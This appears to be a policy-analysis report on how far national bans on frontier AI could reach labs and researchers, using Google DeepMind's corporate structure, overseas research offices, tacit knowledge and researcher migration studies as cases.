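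Capital and customers also tie a company to a country. Re-registering in Singapore would not cancel Anthropic's long-term cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, or change who its largest shareholders are. A state with a large market can also require a company to obey its rules as a condition of selling there, even if the company has no office in the country. Staff tie a company to a country less strongly, since many can work from elsewhere, although Manus left part of its Chinese workforce behind.

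Most labs have these ties mainly to the United States, and Chinese labs have them mainly to China. If the United States forbade frontier training, an American lab would struggle to find enough chips, money and paying customers outside US reach. So the objection is much weaker against a promise by the United States than against one by a state that hosts a foreign lab, because that lab could move its researchers home.

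A lab could also move only the forbidden work, keeping its headquarters, shareholders and customers where they are and setting up a subsidiary in a state outside the agreement to do the training. Its ties to capital and customers would do little by themselves to prevent this, because the company as a whole would stay. To stop it, the home government would have to use its authority over the parent company.

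A government may be able to stop a lab from moving abroad, but it is less certain that it would. China blocked the sale of Manus, and the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia, to avoid losing technology and production. A state that had forgone frontier AI would have to use the same powers to stop its companies from developing the technology elsewhere. It would lose the company's goodwill and perhaps its taxes, and a state that read its promise narrowly might prefer to let the lab go.

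## Google DeepMind, a British laboratory inside an American company

A lab can move to another country without changing its registration or owner if the people who direct it move. Google DeepMind, the unit that develops Google's Gemini models, began in London and has belonged to an American company since 2014. By August 2026, many leaders of its Gemini work were in California.

### From London start-up to Google's AI unit

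Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Britain's official company register, Companies House, lists DeepMind Technologies Limited as incorporated on September 23 of that year, with a registered office in London (*Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million (Daily Sabah, *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*).

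The founders lost their seats on the company's board at once. According to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), all three resigned as directors on January 24, 2014, and three new directors joined the same day. Hassabis continued to run the lab, but as a manager whom Google could replace.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, of a kind that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down, and Hassabis told staff that spring that the talks were over. If they had succeeded, a board in London might have been able to refuse an instruction from Google in California.

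On October 31, 2019, the British company transferred intellectual property to another company in the group as part of a wider reorganization, as DeepMind disclosed in its accounts for that year. The assets had a book value of zero, which is common for things a company invents itself.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research team in California, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis, who was based in London, led Google's main AI work for the next three years.

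### Who employs and pays the London staff

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google whose people work for several companies. DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company, does part of the unit's work. The company's 2024 accounts, published as *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, show in some detail how little it has of its own.

The accounts contain no headcount, because other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ the workforce. Those companies charged DeepMind Technologies £1,012 million for staff and related costs in 2024, up from £826 million the year before. If each person cost between £250,000 and £500,000, that would pay for roughly 2,000 to 4,000 people, but the range is a guess, and "related costs" may include much besides pay. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* gives about 6,000 employees in 2025, without separating London from other offices.

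The company's entire 2024 revenue of £1,325 million came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research. It made a profit of £174 million because it adds a margin to its fees. Google LLC, the American company between Alphabet and the British holding company, promised in writing to support DeepMind financially for at least another year. The directors relied on that promise when they judged that DeepMind could continue in business.

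The company has almost no equipment. At the end of 2024 it owned furniture and fixtures worth £176,000, and it had written off the full value of its computers. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. The 5-gigawatt data center in Belfield's forecast would draw nearly 6,000 times as much. Gemini must therefore train on machines that another part of the group owns or rents.

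The company has two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Yi joined the board on the day the founders left it. Managers make the operational decisions and report to Alphabet's board, which shares the information with the two directors. The 2024 accounts are now old, but the company still operates. *Published reports* (2026), a government record of how companies pay their bills, lists about £15 million in payments from the company to its suppliers in the first half of 2026.

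A regulator that ordered DeepMind Technologies to stop Gemini would be addressing a company with no chips, no employees of its own, and none of the patents and other rights it held until 2019.

### Command moves to California

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab. He and Pichai explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, became senior vice president in charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He advises Kavukcuoglu's team from London and leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

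Kavukcuoglu had already left London for Google's headquarters in Mountain View. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, dates his move to 2026, while Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying the Financial Times, dates it to 2025. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads important work on AI for coding, also moved from Britain to California.

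The August announcement mostly formalised an existing arrangement. The Straits Times reports that oversight of Gemini had gradually passed to Kavukcuoglu, and a Google employee said Hassabis rarely appeared on the floor where the Gemini team works. Hassabis told staff that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

Google had commercial reasons for the change. Researchers remained on two continents after the 2023 merger, and the split slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship, was months behind its planned June launch and that the lab had lost senior researchers to competitors. Google says London remains an important hub, and it has just opened a large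 new office there.

Britain lost a practical means of influencing Gemini in August 2026, although no company changed its nationality. Before the move, a minister could summon the head of the lab to an office across town. Now the person who decides what the Gemini team trains, and when, works within reach of American courts and police.

### What Britain could order

British ministers could use several existing laws against a lab in London. Parliament wrote all of them for other purposes, so a ban on frontier AI would need a new Act.

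Company law gives ministers more power over a company's existence than over its research. They can appoint inspectors to investigate a company and ask a court to wind it up in the public interest. If a court wound up DeepMind Technologies, the staff would keep their jobs because other Alphabet companies employ them, and Google could sign new research contracts through another subsidiary.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review, block or reverse deals that give someone control over a company or a sensitive asset. Buyers must notify the government before completing many deals in 17 sectors, including AI. In November 2022, ministers used the Act to make Nexperia sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales.

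Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can review only deals completed on or after November 12, 2020. That excludes the important deals at DeepMind, which were Google's purchase of the lab in 2014 and the British company's transfer of its intellectual property in 2019. Ministers could still review a new sale of the lab, or perhaps a new transfer of valuable technology to California, but it is less clear that the routine delivery of research under an existing contract would count as a reviewable deal.

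Export licensing could do more damage to the lab's work. Under the Export Control Act 2002, exporters need a license to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, including by email. If ministers added frontier training methods and model weights to the list, staff in London would need a license to share them with colleagues in Mountain View. Britain could refuse those licenses and cut its researchers off from the Gemini project, though they could still work among themselves.

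British police powers apply only within the country. With a warrant, officers can enter an office, seize computers and arrest people, but they need a crime to investigate, which is another reason a ban would need an Act of Parliament. Google opened a data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025. If part of a Gemini training run took place there, police could shut that part down.

### What the United States could order

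Alphabet and Google LLC are American companies with American headquarters, so Congress could forbid them to train models above some limit wherever the machines are. It could also make them responsible for their subsidiaries. Earlier American attempts to control foreign subsidiaries have led to conflicts with other governments, but Alphabet could easily comply. Its executives could tell the London managers to stop, and if the two directors of the British company objected, Alphabet, which controls the shares, could replace them.

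The United States can also cut London researchers off from Gemini without stopping its training. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's latest models, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. If a similar order covered Gemini and did not exempt Google's staff, London researchers without American citizenship would lose access to the model they were helping to build.

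Google does not publish a list of the data centers where it trains Gemini. The table is based on the assumption that most of the training happens in the United States, where Google has much of its computing capacity.

| Order | Work on Gemini in London | Gemini training |
|---|---|---|
| British ban on frontier AI work in Britain | Stops | Continues |
| British court order winding up DeepMind Technologies | Pauses until Google moves the contracts | Continues |
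| British order against a sale or transfer under the 2021 Act | Continues under the existing owner | Continues |
| British refusal of export licenses for training methods and weights | Loses its link to California | Continues without new work from London |
| British police action at a data center in Britain | Continues unless it needs those machines | Loses any share that runs there |
| American ban covering American companies and their subsidiaries | Stops on Alphabet's instructions | Stops |
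| American ban on access by non-Americans | Stops for many of the staff | Continues |

None of the British orders stops Gemini unless Google does a large part of the training in Britain, which seems unlikely. Hindustan Times reports that industrial energy costs in Britain are four times those in Texas, which was one reason OpenAI paused its British data center project in April 2026.

### If Britain forgoes frontier AI and the United States does not

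Suppose Parliament makes it a crime to develop frontier models in Britain and sets up a regulator with power to inspect labs. On the first day, the regulator visits Google's offices in King's Cross, London. It asks which staff work on Gemini, and those staff must stop that work.

If the ban covers research as well as large training runs, much of the Gemini work in London becomes illegal. Hassabis is based in London and advises the people who build Gemini, so his advice could itself be an offense under a ban on research or supervision.

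Google would probably split the London staff. Some could move to Mountain View, if they wanted to and could get American visas. Others could switch to work that the ban allows, such as scientific models. The lab already has a partnership with the British government on materials science, clean energy and the effects of AI on society (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*).

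Kavukcuoglu's team would then continue training Gemini in the United States. It would lose the help of some skilled people, and the next model might arrive later. The delay would probably be shorter than it would have been in 2023, when the head of the lab and more of the senior Gemini staff were in London. Google might even find decisions simpler with teams on one fewer continent.

Britain would have kept its promise on its own territory. If the promise also covered British companies abroad, DeepMind Technologies would have to stay out of frontier work everywhere, but Google could move the work to its American companies, which Britain would have no right to command in California.

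If Britain promised to forgo frontier AI, it could face American trade retaliation as well as lose the lab. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or rules it considers discriminatory against American firms. A British ban would affect Google, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both expanding in London. British officials could answer that the ban applied equally to British companies. Kirkwood sees signs that the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, may already be willing to make concessions on its digital services tax to avoid further tariffs.

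### If the United States forgoes frontier AI and Britain does not

If Congress forbade American companies, and any company they control, to train frontier models, Google would have to stop its training runs in the United States and abroad. Pichai would tell Kavukcuoglu, who would tell his managers, and the work in London would stop the same week, although nothing in British law would require it to.

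The British company would struggle to continue alone. Its directors owe duties to it under British law, but Alphabet can replace them. Google LLC can let its promise of financial support lapse, and other Alphabet companies can stop buying the research that provides all of the company's revenue. It would also need chips from a new supplier and permission to use inventions that belong to other companies in the group.

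The British government might want to save the lab, as the Dutch government wanted to save Nexperia's European business. It could use the 2021 Act to block Alphabet from selling DeepMind Technologies to an unsuitable buyer or from moving valuable assets out of the company. That would preserve a company that owns some old furniture and was owed £459 million by its sister companies at the end of 2024. But the Act gives ministers no power to make an American company pay for research or supply computing. Nexperia had factories and outside customers, whereas DeepMind Technologies sells its research only to its owner's companies.

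Britain would do better to hire the researchers. Those in London could leave Google and join or start companies that have no American parent, so the American ban would not cover those companies through ownership. David Silver, a senior DeepMind researcher, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Straits Times. New companies would still need large numbers of chips, which the American government might refuse to let them have.

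A narrower American promise would have almost the opposite effect. If Congress banned frontier training only on American soil, Google could keep its team in Mountain View and continue training in data centers it rented or built abroad. London would be an obvious place to move the research, since Google already has offices and experienced staff there. Britain could then decide whether to allow a large part of Gemini's development on its territory, which it cannot do now.

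### A British asset or an American one

People who regard DeepMind as a British asset usually point to the companies that have grown up around it. Hindustan Times describes it as the center of a cluster of promising AI companies, including Wayve, which makes software for driverless cars. The British government treats the lab as a partner in national projects. Hassabis was born in London and still works there, and Google has kept thousands of square meters of office space in the city for AI and other staff.

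Isomorphic, Ineffable and the other companies founded by people from the lab strengthen this view. The Straits Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Simon Bouton, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years, plans to leave for CuspAI, another London start-up. Britain keeps the talent Google loses when people like Silver and Bouton leave the company but stay in London.

The view that DeepMind is an American asset starts from who owns and commands it, and it has supporters in Britain too. Shehadi, in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, quoted the opposition politician Ben Spencer as wanting Britain to be a technology superpower "and not a vassal state". Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called for Britain to rely less on overseas tech companies and to back more British ones. Neither was speaking only about DeepMind, but Google is the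 kind of company they had in mind.

The American government has begun to use the lab's work. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its technology, and several employees have publicly said they resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Britain has no comparable power over the models. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for dangers, could not get access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 after the American order, Hindustan Times reports. Ministers can hardly assume that Google's office in King's Cross would always secure them access to Gemini.

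Hassabis also seems to look to Washington for a solution. In July 2026 he called on the United States to create an international body to oversee the most powerful models, according to 24 Kanal's *Google змінює керівництво DeepMind на тлі нової хвилі боротьби за штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Guardian.

The 2026 changes weaken Britain's claim to Gemini much more than its claim to DeepMind's people. If Britain forgoes frontier AI, it will give up work by London researchers that Google may be able to replace or move. It could lose more at a company headquartered in Britain, such as Ineffable, where a ban would apply to managers as well as researchers. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has praised an investment in Ineffable as a way to create a British challenger.

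## Overseas research offices and where a company's capability lies

Other American companies besides Google run research offices abroad. To judge what such an office is worth, a host government has to ask which of the things needed to build a frontier model are in the country.

### Five parts of a frontier capability

A company uses five things to build a frontier model. The first is the weights of its existing models, which can generate training data and serve as a starting point for new models. The second is code and data, meaning the training software, the cleaned text and the records of past experiments. The third is compute. The fourth is tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people pick up on the job and cannot fully write down, such as noticing after two days that a three-week run is going wrong. The fifth is the authority to start a run, which means committing thousands of chips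 and the money to pay for them.

These parts can be in different countries, and two questions help to locate them. If the parent cut the office off tomorrow, what could the people in the host state still build? And if the host closed the office, what would the parent lose? For a typical research office without a large data center, the answers are roughly these:

| Part | If the parent cuts the office off | If the host closes the office |
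|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff can use only models that the company has published | The parent still has its own copies |
| Code and data | Staff lose access to the company's servers, but remember some of the methods | The parent still has its own copies |
| Compute | Staff have to find other chips | The parent loses nothing |
| Tacit skill | Staff keep it | The parent loses the people who refuse to move |
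| Authority to start a run | Staff need a new employer or investor | The parent loses nothing, unless a senior manager worked there |

Tacit skill is all that the host state's residents are sure to keep, and it becomes outdated because training methods change quickly. Engineers learn the new methods by running experiments on many chips. Trade-secret law may also stop former employees from using some of what they know.

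### Research offices and sales offices

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported that staff there had already worked on the coding assistant Codex and the GPT-5.2 model. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reported OpenAI's promise that they would "own key components" of its frontier research. In a software company, owning a component means being responsible for it, and the London team could have that responsibility without being able to start a training run.

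OpenAI and Anthropic then both took much bigger London offices. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* and IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) also report how many people the companies already had in the city, and the latter gives Anthropic's new office 800 seats. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* compares the two companies with Google DeepMind, which is about ten times as large. La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported on November 4 that Meta was completing a plan for about a third of its French staff to leave.

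| Company and place | Staff | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Britain | About 2,000 (early 2026) | Gemini, scientific models | City AM |
| OpenAI, London | About 200 (spring 2026), with about 30 researchers in February | Parts of Codex and GPT-5.2, other business | The Decoder, Tech.eu |
| Anthropic, London | More than 200 (April 2026), with about 60 researchers | Research and sales | IT Channel Oxygen |
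| Meta, France | About 300 (November 2026), before the departures | AI research and the rest of the French business | La Lettre |

Researchers were therefore about 15 percent of OpenAI's London staff and less than 30 percent of Anthropic's. In a LinkedIn post reported by Esrot's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026), the Anthropic manager Pip White described the company's 60 as AI safety researchers, who study how to make models less dangerous. If Britain forbade frontier development, the drafters of the ban would have to decide whether that work could continue, because some safety research involves training models.

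OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin, but the Irish office seems to be mainly commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking for more space there as they competed for customers worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). Ireland could probably forbid frontier research with little effect on either company's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened research offices in Zurich, so a Swiss ban might have more effect.

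Microsoft has spread its Asian research most widely. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, but gives no headcounts. The Singapore lab opened in 2025, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

### Meta's Paris laboratory and the founders of Mistral

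Meta opened a branch of its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in Paris in 2015. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four language models that Meta had trained, the largest of which was competitive with the best of the time. Two of its fourteen authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, soon left Meta. That April they founded the French AI company Mistral with Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind. Within a year Mistral had raised more than €1 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

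If Meta had cut off its French researchers in February 2023, they could still have used much of the work on LLaMA. Meta released the weights to other researchers, the training data came entirely from public sources, and Touvron and colleagues described the models' design and training settings in detail. The main loss would have been the chips, since developing the models took 2,048 of Nvidia's A100s for about five months. Touvron and colleagues do not say where the machines were, but they thank Meta's infrastructure team for its support, and nobody leaving Meta could have taken the machines along. Mistral's investors in effect supplied what was missing, which was compute and the authority to use it.

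The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 36 times as many. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow a run the size of LLaMA's if inspectors approved it, so France could have signed it and still produced people with experience of training such a model.

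The finished models also reflect only part of what the team learned. According to estimates by Touvron and colleagues, the final training runs of the four models used about 30 percent of the electricity that went into developing them. Much of the rest presumably went into experiments and failed runs, which teach engineers what to avoid. Mistral hired some of the people who had learned these lessons at Meta's expense.

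It is harder to say what Meta would have lost if France had closed the laboratory. Meta lost most of the LLaMA team anyway. Only three of the fourteen LLaMA authors still worked there when TechRepublic published *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, and Meta spent heavily to replace such people. It set up its new superintelligence team in the United States, which frustrated existing staff, according to heise's *FAIR*. In October 2025 it cut jobs at FAIR, according to R&D World, but Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that it was still recruiting for TBD Lab, a newer unit.

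Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who had made Meta's Paris laboratory one of its main AI research sites, then left to found AMI Labs, also in Paris. Lautier points out in *Meta supprime une centaine de postes en France* that Meta spared the Paris researchers when it cut 94 French jobs in 2024, and doubts that working in the laboratory still protects anyone from layoffs. La Lettre's figure of 300 staff covers the whole French subsidiary, so the researchers' share of the new departures is unclear. Still, a French order to close the laboratory would probably have hurt Meta in 2022 and would do much less harm to its frontier work today.

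*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), by the consultancy Asterès, traced 123 people who had joined FAIR's Paris laboratory since 2015, about half of them as doctoral students. Of those who had left Meta, 90 percent were still in France. Nine had moved to Mistral and six to Google DeepMind's Paris office. Three of the six founders of Kyutai, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris, also came from FAIR.

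Meta paid for the study, and Asterès took the careers from LinkedIn profiles. Its count of the people who had left varies between 31 and 35, but a few errors would not change the finding that most of them stayed in France. More seriously, Asterès had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have stayed without Meta. Asterès accepts that it cannot prove the laboratory caused its alumni's later successes.

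### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998. Its former staff include senior leaders at the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, an August 2026 Reuters report in Business Standard. American export controls now limit the chips and AI models that Microsoft's engineers in China can use. Under the cut-off test, the laboratory has already lost some access to compute and weights, though Microsoft still employs its people.

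Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to move some of its best people. In 2024 it offered jobs in the United States and three other Western countries to 1,000 top engineers in China, and about a third accepted. Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and technology companies instead, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

Those numbers come from two unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed that it had made offers, but not how many. Mora's earlier article, *Microsoft Wants Its Engineers in China to Leave the Country*, put the group at 700 to 800. The offers also went to cloud engineers, so they are weaker evidence about the research laboratory than they seem. Even so, if roughly two thirds of the engineers offered a transfer turn it down, closing an office will leave much of its skill in the host country.

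China could use that skill because its companies and universities already wanted to hire these people. France had fewer such employers in 2023, so Lample and Lacroix helped start one.

If China closed the Beijing laboratory, Microsoft would lose access to some very good engineers, and that access was one of its reasons for staying in the country. It has been reducing this risk for several years. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was applying for visas to move Beijing researchers to a new laboratory in Vancouver. The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* put the number at up to 40 and noted that Microsoft disputed the report, saying it would staff Vancouver from laboratories around the world. TechNode (2023) added that the new laboratory would be organizationally aligned with the one in Beijing. A Chinese ban on residents supervising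 frontier research could therefore affect managers in Beijing while the Vancouver team continued under someone else.

Microsoft would probably not lose the ability to train its own large models, because a separate unit, Microsoft AI, builds them. In 2026 Microsoft moved a group called AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, and the group's leader, John Langford, resigned. According to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*, he described his new colleagues' philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He was unhappy, which may have biased his account, but it suggests that research groups have little say over the largest training runs, even when they are in the same country as the people who control them.

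Microsoft kept its AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou when it cut cloud jobs in China in June 2026, the Miami Herald reported.

### Latent capacity or a drain on talent

One view is that an overseas office gives its host country a latent frontier capacity, because the office's staff could build frontier models for a local employer if the country needed them to. Mistral is the best evidence for this view. Two of its founders started the company, a French competitor to Meta, about two months after publishing a strong model at Meta. The Chinese case also fits, since many of the engineers who refused to leave later did research for Chinese employers.

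The opposing view is that the office takes talent that local companies and universities would otherwise have, and leaves the host country with nothing it can command. Asterès's figures also support this view. Of the 59 people who had joined FAIR Paris as researchers or engineers, 50 still worked for Meta in 2025. So did 16 of the 42 who had finished their doctorates there, many of whom French universities had helped to train. While they worked for Meta, the French government could not direct their research.

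After the temporary American block on foreign access to Anthropic's models, George Williamson, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned against depending only on "systems we can't inspect or control". Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson wants smaller, nationally owned models because his institute cannot afford to compete with the big labs. He did not propose using London's researchers to match the frontier companies.

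The two views differ mostly on what the researchers would do without the foreign office. The office draws talent away from local companies if the researchers would otherwise have worked there, but it keeps them within reach of a local employer if they would otherwise have moved to California. The refusals in China suggest that many engineers put family and home above their employer, which favors the first possibility. But China had well-funded AI companies to hire them, and a smaller country might not.

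The latent capacity also depends on the number of researchers and on money. About 30 OpenAI researchers in London could form the core of a start-up, and the 2,000 people at Google DeepMind could staff a large laboratory. Either group would need billions of dollars' worth of chips to reach today's frontier, far more than LLaMA used. Without those chips or investors willing to buy them, a government has only a group of skilled people whose knowledge is going out of date.

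A state that forbids research as well as large training runs will gradually lose its AI researchers. If France had forbidden both in 2022, Lample and Lacroix could not have worked on LLaMA in Paris, and they would have had less reason to start Mistral there.

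## Researchers who change country or employer

A researcher who leaves a lab takes along methods, judgment and contacts. The methods include settings that worked, such as the mix of training data, and knowledge of which published ideas failed on large models. Judgment means knowing which of ten promising experiments is worth running on a thousand chips for a week. Contacts matter because a well-known researcher can bring former colleagues and investors to a new project.

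Researchers who leave a company take only what they know, unless they copy its files, which is usually illegal. The more a lab's ability depends on its researchers' knowledge, the more of it leaves with them.

### Can a country forget how to build frontier AI?

The best-known argument that such skill matters comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and the recollections of bomb designers that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They argued that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying.

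An article in The Independent summarized the argument with a story about the physicist Edward Teller. A colleague advised him not to join Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

A nuclear program needs more than skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a place to test. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 and tested a close copy in 1949. It spent much of those four years producing plutonium, so they do not measure how long it took to acquire the skill.

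The argument is weaker for AI, because much more of the method is public. Meta published the design and training settings of LLaMA, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has described its main models in seven papers. Training code is also more complete than an engineering drawing, because it contains every instruction the computer will follow, whereas a machinist has to work out how to cut the part in the drawing.

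AI agents further weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so its weights now hold some of the skill that engineers used to build up over years. A company can keep a copy of a good coding model indefinitely, whereas bomb designers retire and die. A country that stopped frontier work for a decade but kept such a model would have less to relearn than the argument suggests.

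Still, writing code is different from deciding which experiments to run, and the leading American companies no longer publish the details of their largest training runs. DeepSeek's papers provide a little evidence that experience builds up in a team. According to the Hoover Institution, an American research center, 31 people are credited on all seven papers, the same number as were credited on all of the first five. But companies also keep good staff for many other reasons.

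A state that forgoes frontier AI could expect to lose some, but probably not all, of its ability to build it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. Governments that want a lasting agreement may welcome that loss, while a government that wants to be able to leave in five years may prefer to keep its researchers in practice.

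### Where researchers have gone

Studies of AI researchers who move give different answers, partly because they start from different groups. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts with people already working in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) starts with the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. The Hoover Institution published an update to that study in June 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares arrivals and departures in 21 countries.

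| Source | People studied | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference who had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions | Looked up where each worked in 2025 | 87 still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese ones, 3 elsewhere |
| Zegart and Johnston | 223 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers | Career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, for the 201 with known employers or universities | 111 had been only at Chinese institutions; 49 had been at a US one |
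| Hoover Institution | 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven papers | Career histories as in 2025, for 271 people | 145 had been only at Chinese institutions; 80 had been at a US one |
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors outside China | Arrivals minus departures, as a 12-month rolling average | US net inflow fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 |

Sheehan and Zhuang found that nearly nine in ten stayed in the United States, whereas most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience went back to China. The two findings are compatible because everyone on a DeepSeek paper has worked with a Chinese company, so a researcher who moved to California and stayed there would rarely appear in that sample. The DeepSeek studies therefore cannot show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. They are better evidence that a company can build strong models mostly with people who have never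 worked or studied abroad.

The DeepSeek data also probably contain some errors. Zegart and Johnston list current employers that include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models. They also say that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moved back and forth between China and the United States, although according to press profiles he has studied and worked only in China. The catalog has probably merged some authors with other people of the same name. If so, the true share of DeepSeek's authors with American experience may be lower than a quarter. Of the 49 authors with American ties in the 2025 data, 31 had spent only one year in the United States.

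Even a few researchers who move can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

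Fewer Chinese researchers may be coming to the United States. American institutions employed 59 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Even so, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

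Stanford HAI's figures for Europe show little movement in 2025. Britain gained slightly (5.2), Germany lost slightly (−2.4) and France was close to zero. These numbers are tiny beside the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the same data place in the United States. The data come from Zeki, a company that finds people through their papers, models and other public work. A researcher who moved late in 2025 may not have published since, so part of the American decline could be due to a delay in the records. The data also leave out talent in China, so they are a poor guide to who has gone back there.

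None of these studies measured what researchers do when their government forbids their work. The 87 who stayed in America faced years of visa trouble and suspicion of Chinese scientists, but they could keep their jobs. If the United States forgoes frontier AI, many of them would lose the reason they stayed, and well-funded labs in China would be ready to hire them unless China did the same.

### The American rule on chip engineers

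In October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export rules on chips for China that required "U.S. persons" to get a license before supporting the development or production of chips at Chinese plants that made advanced logic or memory chips. The term covered American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. They needed the license even if the equipment they worked on contained nothing American.

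Within days of the rule, the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American suppliers pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese maker of memory chips. Some executives of Chinese chip companies were American citizens and had to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship. It is hard to tell how much the rule slowed China's chip industry, because the department restricted sales of equipment at the same time.

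A year later the department exempted Americans who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands. An American engineer at ASML then had to follow ASML's rules and Dutch law, so in practice the employer's nationality, rather than the engineer's, determined which rules applied.

Washington could write a similar rule for frontier training. It would still apply to an American citizen who moved to a lab in Paris or Abu Dhabi, but not to a Chinese citizen who had worked in California on a temporary visa and then gone home. That is a large gap because many of America's top researchers studied in China, although some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

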